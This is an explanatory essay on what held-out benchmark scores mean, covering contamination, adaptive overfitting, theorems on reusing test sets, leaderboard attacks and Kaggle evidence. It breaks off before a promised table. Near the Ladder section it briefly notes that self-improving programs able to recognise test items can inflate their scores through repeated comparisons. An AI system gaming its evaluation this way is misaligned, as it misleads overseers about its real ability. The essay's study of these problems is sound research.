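# What held-out AI benchmark scores mean when developers train towards the benchmark

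## What does a held-out score measure, and how can it mislead?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of 164 small programming tasks in Python. A model's score is usually the percentage of problems it gets right. Developers publish these scores in release announcements, customers use them to compare models, and researchers use them to decide whether a new training method works. They mostly treat a HumanEval score as evidence of how well the model will handle new programming problems. The score is good evidence of this only under certain conditions, which are less likely to hold when developers train a model towards the test. Developers can do this without ever seeing a test question.

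### The holdout method

A *training set* is the data from which a model learns. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and a large model can fit many examples by memorising them. Success on the training set therefore proves little about whether the model can solve new problems, so researchers measure it on a *test set* of problems that were not used in training. A *holdout* is a set of problems kept back for this purpose. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) say a holdout must come from the same distribution as the data it is compared with and must stay hidden throughout development. A developer who uses scores on the holdout to choose between two versions of a model breaks the second condition, even without training on the problems.

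Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern form of held-out testing to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded machine vision and translation projects that promised a great deal, and it wanted to know whether they were making progress. Each task in its Common Task Framework came with public data for building models and test data that nobody had seen. Language model developers today assemble their own training data, much of it from the web, and seldom publish it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that most models come with no public figures on how much test material was in their training data, and that outsiders cannot measure it. In most cases, readers therefore have to take the developer's word that the test material was kept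 out of training.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for a test score to estimate accuracy on new problems. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough items for the average to be stable. If all three hold, the score is a sound estimate of how the model would do on further problems from the same source, but not of anything broader.

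### How precise is a score?

That source needs a name. The *test distribution* is the population of problems from which a benchmark's items came, including their format, their sources and their difficulty. For GSM8K it would be all the word problems that the same writers might have produced under the same instructions. Most of this population is imaginary, but it is a useful fiction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that a benchmark's questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population", and from this he gets the standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole population. For questions marked right or wrong, with a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* questions, it is

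standard error = √( *s* (1 − *s*) / *n* )

A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The difference between two models' scores is even noisier. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of nearly 3, so a 4-point lead on 500 items could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Even so, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items, and that most published evaluations still report no error bars.

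The formula can also understate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in Miller's table but only 588 groups of related questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several at once. Allowing for this raised the standard error in his example from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The approximation behind the formula fails on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it below a few hundred items. That warning applies to HumanEval, which has 164 items.

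### Two gaps

People who consult a benchmark usually want to draw a conclusion about something other than the test distribution. A school choosing a tutoring program cares about its own pupils' homework, and a software firm cares about bugs in its own code. Call these the *target tasks*: the wider set of tasks about which the reader of a score wants to draw a conclusion. The amount by which the score overstates performance on them splits into two parts:

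score − accuracy on the target tasks = sampling gap + transfer gap

The *sampling gap* is the score on the particular test items minus accuracy on the whole test distribution. The *transfer gap* is accuracy on the test distribution minus accuracy on the target tasks. The equation holds because accuracy on the test distribution is subtracted in the first gap and added in the second, so it cancels. Either gap can be negative. The split is useful because the two gaps have different causes, and a check that detects one can miss the other.

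Chance always produces some sampling gap, and the standard error gives its typical size. Over many draws of the items, the gap averages out to zero. But if the model is no longer independent of the items, the gap also has a systematic upward part, which the standard error does not include because its formula assumes independence. The transfer gap cannot be measured by adding items from the same source. A million more GSM8K-style problems would pin down a model's accuracy on such problems to within a tenth of a point, but the school would still know no more about the model's accuracy on its pupils' homework.

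The closest precedent for this decomposition comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks by repeating the original procedures, then split the difference between old and new scores into three terms. Their "adaptivity gap", between the old test items and the population they were drawn from, is the same as the sampling gap. Their "distribution gap" is between the old population and the new one, and their "generalization gap" is the chance error from sampling the new test items. The distribution gap resembles the transfer gap, but Recht and colleagues were trying to make their two populations identical, while GSM8K and a pupil's homework are expected to differ. Freiesleben and Zezulka make much the same distinction in terms from psychological testing. They say that reusing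 test data threatens a benchmark's internal validity, and that failure to carry over to related tasks threatens its external validity.

### Three ways to inflate a score

*Contamination* means that training data contains test items or material derived from them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a blatant case. When its researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a HumanEval task, the model answered it and then wrote out the next four tasks in order with their reference solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". They recovered 96% of HumanEval from the model this way. Such contamination widens the sampling gap because the model does better on the published items than it would on fresh ones from the same population.

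Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, describe a milder form, *soft contamination*, which is training on items equivalent in content to test items but worded differently. These duplicates are common, and filters that look for matching text miss them. The training corpus of the open model Olmo contains such duplicates for every item in the test set of MBPP, a programming benchmark. Soft contamination is harder to classify because its benefit may or may not spread beyond the duplicated items. If it does not, the benefit belongs to the sampling gap. If it spreads to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, it belongs to the transfer gap.

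*Adaptive overfitting* is the inflation that arises when developers use earlier scores on a test set to choose later models. It can happen even if no test item is in the training data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains the underlying problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. If you test enough colours for a link with acne, one of them will pass the usual threshold for significance. Similarly, suppose a developer trains a hundred versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and runs them all on the same 500 items. If their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 75%, and about 5 points of that score will be luck. This too is a sampling gap. Mathematicians have proved limits on how large it can grow under various rules for reusing a test set.

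*Distribution targeting* means deliberately training on data made or chosen to resemble the test distribution, without using the test items themselves. A developer might have a strong model write a hundred thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K and train on those. A developer might also select existing text that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this using only the benchmarks' training sets for matching, and removed test items from the data. Across more than 500 models, standard data selection would have needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing power to match the method's results. The models trained on data matched to standard benchmarks scored highest on those benchmarks, "but at the cost of broader capabilities".

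That procedure does not affect the sampling gap. The test items are as new to the model as any others from the same population, and the model's accuracy on that population has risen. But the transfer gap may widen if accuracy on the target tasks rises by less. Only experiments can show whether it does. Training on word problems, for example, could make a model better at arithmetic generally, in which case both accuracies would rise together and the score would not be misleading.

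### What other writers call it

"Distribution targeting" is not an established term, and the literature has several similar terms that imply different judgements of the practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks at training time. Their term is broader than "distribution targeting" and includes adding question-and-answer templates to the training text, and even choosing a data mixture because models trained on it did well on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues hold that none of this is malpractice, but they find that it distorts comparisons between models.

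"Benchmaxxing" is a more accusing term. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues use it in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* to mean synthetic training data that closely resembles a benchmark without containing its test set, which is nearly the same as distribution targeting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word more broadly, to include tuning to a benchmark's answer format and guessing what its grader rewards, and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test examples themselves enter training.

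The oldest of these usages is also the broadest. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a large Stanford comparison of 30 language models, counted a model as contaminated if it had been exposed to the evaluation distribution at all, "even though this training may be very intentional". Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued that such exposure undermines claims about what a model can do from a handful of examples in its prompt. They called their view consequentialist because it considered whether the evaluation stayed valid, regardless of what the developer had intended. They graded contamination as *strong* if a model had seen data from the evaluation distribution extensively, and *weak* if it had seen only a marginal fraction. T0++, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of 55 datasets, was graded "strong" on six of HELM's tests, while the largest GPT-3 model was graded "weak" on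 six.

HELM's reasoning is sound, since a reader misled by a score will not much care how it happened. But the broad definition uses one word for two problems that need different remedies. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) keep the word but divide contamination into five types by remedy. One is "distributional" contamination, where new items follow an old pattern. They argue that a private test set prevents only one of the five types, the direct leakage of items. An invented example shows why.

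### Two models with the same score

Suppose the makers of a benchmark write 1,000 problems and publish a random 500. The other 500 are a *private split*, meaning test items drawn the same way as the public ones but never shown to developers. Recht and colleagues knew of no such split for the image benchmarks they studied, so they had to rebuild the tests by hand and could not separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for any single model. Suppose there is also a *control benchmark*, a second test of the same ability with different writers and a different format, which stands in for the target tasks. Two models score as follows, in percent, with the gaps in percentage points.

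| | Public items | Private split | Control benchmark | Sampling gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The models score the same on the public problems, but A drops from 80 to 70 on the private ones. With 500 problems in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Either A's training data contained the published problems or its developers tuned it against the public score for a long time.

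B solves 80% of the problems in both the published set and the private split, because its developers trained it on many other problems of the same kind and not on the published ones. On the control benchmark it does no better than A. Someone who relied on the private split alone would put B ten points ahead of A, although the two models are equally good at the tasks that matter here.

The control benchmark may be harder, so B's 20-point gap doesn't yet prove targeting. One way to check is to run models that nobody could have trained towards the test. Haimes and colleagues did this when they wrote a hidden counterpart to part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They first confirmed that models trained before TruthfulQA came out did about equally well on both versions. They then attributed the inflation they found in newer models, which reached 16 points, to the test's publication.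 The same check would work for B. If an older model scores 50 on both the public items and the control benchmark, the control is probably no harder and B's gap needs another explanation. If the older model scores 50 on the public items and 30 on the control, the difference in difficulty could account for B's entire gap.

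## What do the theorems on reusing a test set guarantee?

The standard error applies to one model tested once. Developers run a popular benchmark on thousands of models over several years, and those who build the later models know how the earlier ones scored. Since 2014, computer scientists have proved how large the sampling gap can become under these conditions and designed scoring procedures that keep it small. The guarantees are strong, but they often require far larger test sets than language model developers use.

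### Models fixed in advance

The easiest case is a batch of models that developers finish before anyone scores them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far a score is likely to stray from the model's accuracy on the test distribution. With *n* independent items, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the *k* separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the combined inequality:

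Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

For 1,000 models, the logarithm is about 10.6. On a test of 10,000 items this makes ε about 0.023, so we can be 95% confident that all 1,000 scores lie within 2.3 points of the models' true accuracies. On a test of 500 items the margin is 10.3 points.

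The number of models has little effect on the margin of error because the formula uses its logarithm. On 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million. For a given margin, the number of models that a test set can evaluate grows exponentially with the number of items. These margins are wider than those based on the standard error because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any test size.

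### When scores guide the next submission

The union bound applies only if the list of models does not depend on the test items. A developer who uses a score to decide what to try next breaks this condition, since different items would have produced a different score and perhaps a different next model. Blum and Hardt show how much this can matter by describing an attack on a test of true-or-false questions with hidden answers. The attack involves no machine learning.

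1. The attacker fills in *k* answer sheets by flipping coins and submits them all.
2. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the kept sheets, and submits the result.

Every coin-flip sheet has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score on *n* questions typically differs from 50% by about 1/(2√*n*) through luck. The kept sheets were the lucky ones, so each is slightly more likely than not to get a given test question right. A majority vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the final sheet's score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), although it would still get only half of any fresh questions right.

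In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) makes the attack more efficient by reversing every answer on the answer sheets that score below chance, instead of discarding those sheets. In a simulation with 1,000 questions, 1,000 submissions raised the attacker's score from 50% to about 80%. A normal approximation gives almost the same figure and can be used to compare the attack with the earlier guarantees.

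| Error in percentage points | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance (95% bound) | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 models fixed in advance (95% bound) | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote after 1,000 coin-flip submissions (typical inflation) | 37 | 10 |

Only the last submission in this attack depends on any score. The first thousand could have been written in advance, so the 2.3-point guarantee holds for them. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one extra round of adaptivity is enough to replace log *k* with *k* in the worst-case error.

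Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt show that it still works whenever the rounding is no coarser than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores much more finely at the time, to five decimal places.

Guessing by coin flip would not work on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines how much having more possible labels protects a test against an attacker who starts with no idea of the answers. But an attacker can start from models that already do well. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attack language model benchmarks by submitting "routers", each of which sends every question at random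 to one of two existing models. The final router sends each question to the model that most of the successful routers chose for it. This is the coin-flip attack with a choice between two models instead of between true and false.

A guarantee that covers every possible developer must hold even against the attack. Ordinary developers are not trying to extract the answers, and we need evidence from real competitions to know how much they overfit in practice.

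### Thresholdout

One remedy is to put an algorithm between the developer and the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes one called Thresholdout. The developer can use the training set freely but can access the test set only by sending queries to the algorithm. Each query is a function that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to know its average over the distribution the data come from. To measure a classifier's accuracy, for example, the function could give 1 to each point the classifier labels correctly and 0 to the others.

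Thresholdout has three settings: a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and an "overfitting budget" *B*. It handles each query as follows.

1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and takes the difference between the two.
3. It compares this difference with *T* plus some random noise. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.
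4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
5. If the difference is above it, it returns the holdout average with fresh Laplace noise added, reduces the budget by one and redraws part of the threshold's noise.

In step 4 the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout, only that it roughly agrees with the training average, which anyone with the training set could have computed. Step 5 reveals more about the holdout, so it uses up some of the budget.

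The main guarantee is Theorem 25 in the paper. Choose a tolerance τ, a failure probability β and a number of queries *m*, and set *T* = 3τ/4 and σ = τ / (96 ln(4*m*/β)). Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average on the distribution, for as long as fewer than *B* queries have had training averages more than τ/2 away from the truth. The number of items this requires in the holdout is of order

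( ln(*m*/β) / τ² ) × min( *B*, √( *B* ln( ln(*m*/β) / τ ) ) )

The first factor is roughly the holdout size needed for *m* queries fixed in advance. The second is how many times larger the holdout must be when queries can depend on earlier answers, and it depends mainly on the budget. The number of queries an analyst can ask can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of queries that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of that size.

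"Of order" leaves out some large constants. Suppose an analyst wants 1,000 answers, all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the queries were fixed in advance, about 2,100 items would be enough, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. With the constants in the proof, Thresholdout needs about 7 million, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof are "not intended for direct application", and used less demanding ones in their experiment.

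That experiment imitates a common way of building a classifier. The researchers generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points. Each point had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a fair coin, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set, and combined them into a classifier by a simple vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused holdout. This works much like the coin-flip attack, because each attribute is a random guess that the analyst keeps if it happens to do slightly better than chance.

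When the analyst used Thresholdout to access the holdout instead, with a threshold of 0.04 and Gaussian noise in place of Laplace noise, the overfitting to the holdout almost disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be up to 4 points off, because the algorithm returns the training accuracy whenever it is within the threshold of the holdout accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout despite the noise.

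### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The proof relies on differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. (This ε is different from the error ε in Hoeffding's inequality.) When ε is small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person's record was in the database.

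Noise makes this possible. In a holdout of 10,000 items, replacing one item changes an average by at most 0.01 of a percentage point. If the algorithm adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 point, the replacement changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^0.01, or about 1%.

A model is overfitted when the choice of that model depended on peculiarities of the sample, and the noise in differentially private answers hides those peculiarities from the analyst. Suppose one holdout item were replaced with a fresh one from the same distribution. If the answers were differentially private, the analyst would have received nearly the same answers with nearly the same probability, and so would probably have built the same model. The model's success on the original item therefore cannot depend much on that item having been in the holdout, and the model should do about as well on the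 fresh one. Since this is true of every item, the holdout score must be close to the model's accuracy on the distribution.

Other notions of stability also limit overfitting in a single analysis, but Dwork and colleagues chose differential privacy because its guarantee extends to repeated use. If each answer is private, the whole sequence is private too, even when each query depends on earlier answers, although the guarantee weakens as answers accumulate. The analyst cannot undo the protection by processing the answers further. The total privacy loss after *B* noisy answers from a holdout of size *n* grows roughly as √*B*/*n*, so *B* can grow as the square of *n* before the loss becomes serious. This is the source of Hardt's rule of thumb that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly as the square of its size.

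### A limit on answering every query

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about *n*³ adaptive queries from *n* samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about *n*², which is essentially what differential privacy achieves. Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

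Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the distribution but not which items are in the sample, and who works out the sample from the answers. The method comes from anti-piracy work. A film company can put a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy. If several customers combine their copies to hide the marks, the company can still trace the pirated film to at least one of them. In the proof, the sample items correspond to those customers and the algorithm's answers to the pirated film. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about *n*² queries to identify one item, then excludes that item and starts again, which makes about *n*³ queries in all. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the items, the algorithm is in effect working from the few that remain, and the analyst can easily find a query that the algorithm gets badly wrong.

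Steinke and Ullman reduce the number of queries by a factor of *n*, to about *n*². Their code is designed for a case more like a television series, where the company sees each pirated episode before it sends out the next one and cuts off pirates as it identifies them. Their analyst likewise identifies the items during a single sequence of queries.

The limit applies only if there are many more possible items than the sample could cover, which is easily true of text benchmarks. Even within the limit, the best known algorithms until recently needed many more samples than the best known lower bounds. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) nearly closes this gap. Answering *k* adaptive queries to within an error of α takes about *k*/α² items if every query uses fresh ones, about √*k*/α² with earlier methods based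 on differential privacy, and about √*k*/α + 1/α² with the new method. For 10,000 queries with an error of 1 point, that is 100 million, 1 million and 20,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, which may be large. The researchers verified the result in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer.

### The Ladder

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must answer every query accurately. A leaderboard mainly needs to show the best result so far, and Blum and Hardt designed their Ladder algorithm around this weaker requirement. The algorithm has one setting, a step size η, and handles each submission as follows.

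1. It scores the submission on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the displayed record by more than η, it displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. If not, it displays the old record again.

A competitor whose submission falls short learns only that it fell short. Blum and Hardt measure success by the "leaderboard error", the largest gap at any time between the displayed record and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far.

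Their proof works by counting, which is easiest to see in a simpler procedure. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok consider a scientist who tests one hypothesis after another on a holdout that returns only "true" or "false", and who stops at the first success. Every answer before that is "false", so the scientist could have written down the whole sequence of hypotheses beforehand by assuming that each one would fail. A sequence of 1,000 hypotheses is therefore in effect fixed in advance, and the 2.3-point guarantee for 10,000 items applies.

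The Ladder allows more than one possible history, but not very many. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the record rises by roughly η or more each time, so it can change only about 1/η times. With a step of 10 points, that is about ten changes, however many submissions arrive. A list of the submissions that changed the record, with the value each one set, fully describes a history and takes about (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits. Each history leads a given competitor to one particular next model. The set of all models that could appear is therefore large but fixed in advance, and the union bound applies to the whole set.

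The remaining question is how large to make the step. A small step makes for a precise display but a long list of possible histories, which weakens the union bound. With a large step, the step itself becomes the main source of error. The best compromise gives a leaderboard error of order

( log(*kn*) / *n* )^(1/3)

Zheng later removed the *n* from the logarithm, leaving (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). The number of submissions again appears only inside a logarithm, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error grows as √*k* under the coin-flip attack. The Ladder resists that attack because every new record makes the next one harder to set. Only about log *k* of *k* random sheets change the displayed score, so the attacker has little to combine.

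This is also how the Ladder avoids the hardness results. The analysts in those proofs need an accurate answer to every query to identify the sample, but the Ladder usually repeats an old score.

Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even for models fixed in advance. That left a gap between the exponent of 1/3 in their own guarantee and the limit of 1/2. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the exponent to 2/5 by adding noise to the comparison and to the displayed score. On a million items, ignoring logarithms and constants, exponents of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2 correspond to errors of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 points. Hardt also showed that no algorithm that displays scores close to the measured ones can do better than 1/3, so some such change was necessary. He found that improving on 2/5 would require progress on the general problem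 of answering adaptive queries. Gribelyuk and colleagues have since made progress of that kind, though their paper is not about leaderboards.

Counting histories is also useful for systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program or an agent and keeps the version that scores best. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a procedure that reveals only whether each new version is promoted, and divides the permitted error among all possible histories of these decisions. Each promotion is then a valid statistical test, even on a benchmark that the system has used many times. However, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that if the programs can recognise individual test items, comparisons that reveal only which version scored higher can inflate the final score as fast as the counting bound allows.

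### Several accounts, several rankings

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. Zheng proves a version for a competitor with *M* accounts, in which the error is of order

( *M* log *k* / *n* )^(1/3)

The number of accounts matters far more than the number of submissions because it is outside the logarithm. Each account has its own record to beat, so a competitor who opens a new account for every submission sets a record every time, and the Ladder then reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard. Competition rules usually forbid multiple accounts. Blum and Hardt also suggest a more cautious design that does not need the assumption, because it keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

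Even if each competitor has only one account, the Ladder needs a large test set to guarantee a small error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that an error of 1 point takes a million test items, more than most competitions could supply. Putting 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence into the full inequality raises the figure to about 22 million. These are upper bounds, and Zheng notes that the Ladder may do better, since nobody had found an attack that reached them.

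Blum and Hardt offer a more practical version that sets its own step size, using a statistical test of whether the new submission improves on the old one. It comes with no guarantee, and Zheng found a way to beat it. The attacker submits an answer sheet that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one with a zero at each attempt. Two sheets that differ in only two answers have almost identical results, so the test requires only a tiny improvement, and a swap that corrects both answers passes. By keeping the swaps that pass, the attacker can raise the score by two correct answers at a time.

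A similar weakness appears when a model can be best in several ways. Many language model leaderboards report a score for each task and let readers weight the tasks as they like. A model that is mediocre on average may set a record under some weighting, and every record reveals information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only as log *k*. But once the number of criteria is on the order of log *k*, the required size grows as √*k*, the same as for answering every query.

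Allouah and Duchi tested this with their router attack on four language model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. One leaderboard revealed only new records for the average score. The other revealed the task-by-task results of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. For each set of trials, they calculated the 90th percentile of the gap between reused and held-out scores. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this was 4.1 points for the first leaderboard and 8.4 for the second. The attacker's router ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials with the first leaderboard and 95% with the second. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

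### What the theorems assume

The guarantees hold for any competitor, however ingenious or dishonest, and for any method of building a model. But the standard versions require the test items to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so they do not cover tests like DROP, whose questions come in related groups. Dwork and colleagues extend part of their argument to samples that are not independent, but with weaker bounds.

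The theorems also assume that the hidden answers influence the competitor only through the scores the algorithm releases. Contamination violates this assumption, and adding noise to the leaderboard scores or rounding them doesn't help.

All of these procedures estimate accuracy on the distribution that supplied the test items. In Blum and Hardt's notation, the theorems compare *R*_S, the average loss on the sample, with *R*_D, the expected loss on the distribution *D* from which the sample was drawn. The difference between the two is the sampling gap, measured in errors instead of correct answers. The theorems do not involve the target tasks, so a leaderboard could satisfy all of them and still have a transfer gap of any size.

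## How much have competitors overfitted public leaderboards?

The coin-flip attack shows how far a determined competitor could inflate a score. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured how much ordinary competitors overfitted in 120 Kaggle competitions. It found little overfitting, typically less than 1 point of accuracy even among the top submissions.

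### Kaggle's private test sets

Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Competitors receive all the items without the answers and submit a prediction for each. They are not supposed to know which part an item belongs to. The leaderboard shows only public scores until the competition ends, when Kaggle releases the private scores that decide the winner. Competitors may have tuned their models to the public items but had no feedback on the private ones, so public accuracy minus private accuracy estimates the sampling gap.

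Roelofs and colleagues chose 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 that were scored by plain accuracy, because Kaggle's published data contains only total scores, which are enough to calculate error bars for accuracy but not for the other metrics.

They first plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for every submission. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the trend stayed close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If competitors had been overfitting badly, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

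Next they looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores still roughly matched in two and differed by about 1 point in the other two. In one of those two, a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher, which is the opposite of overfitting. In the other, the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, the public scores were higher. Allstate had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items. With that many submissions, the coin-flip attack would gain about 20 points on a true-or-false test of the same size.

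Finally, they tested whether chance could explain the gaps. Their null model holds fixed the number of mistakes a submission makes on the whole test set and splits the items at random into a public and a private part. The p-value is the probability that such a split would produce a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed. If nobody had overfitted, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the four largest competitions had too many small ones. The excess was greatest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among first submissions, when teams had had the least opportunity to adapt.

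Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Picking submissions by their public score favours lucky ones even if nobody adapted a model to those scores. The null model also gives every submission its own random split, whereas all the submissions to a competition share one. Many competitors use the same software libraries, so if the public items happen to suit one kind of model, thousands of submissions will show the same gap. On a large test set, even a small gap is statistically significant. In the Allstate competition, for example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24 points, so a 1-point gap is about four standard errors. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), a referee suggested the more precise conclusion that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists, but that its extent is mild.

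The competition with the most submissions (35,247), which involved predicting voting outcomes, is harder to interpret because the paper's main text lists 249,344 public items and an appendix lists 696. If 696 is correct, a difference of a couple of points could easily arise by chance and hide a modest amount of overfitting.

### The outliers

For each competition scored on accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most of these averages lay between −2 and +2 points, roughly symmetrically around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause for each in the competition's data description, its forum or correspondence with its organiser.

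| Competition | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Organisers cut up time series and put different pieces in each part |
| Decoding the Human Brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Recordings from only seven people, divided by person |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
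| PadhAI: Text - Non Text Classification | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

They do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Their results suggest 10,000 items, about 60 times the size of HumanEval, as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

The other 86 competitions looked similar, but the researchers had no error bars for these and could only judge the plots by eye. Most of the exceptions also had faulty splits. In several, competitors knew which items were public because the organisers had divided the data by date or released it in stages. In a cancer treatment competition, a team found the first test set and its answers on a public website, and the organisers had to release a second test set.

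Another NeurIPS referee objected to setting such cases aside. A brain decoder is meant to work on new people, so dividing the recordings by person is a realistic test, and a random split would make the decoder look better than it is. In the referee's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the two parts of the data come from similar but slightly different distributions. Roelofs and colleagues themselves suggest that shifts in the data may be a more pressing problem than test set reuse.

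They acknowledge other limits. They did not study regression, in which models predict a quantity instead of a category, or competitions on other platforms. Competitors had the private items, though not the answers, and could in principle have adapted to those items, which would hide some overfitting. Like any private split, Kaggle's cannot reveal a transfer gap, so the study leaves distribution targeting an open question.

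### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kaggle competitions last for months, but researchers had been tuning models on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for them. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the team did the labelling, which students had done for the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels.

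Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an early model and a leading model on each benchmark.

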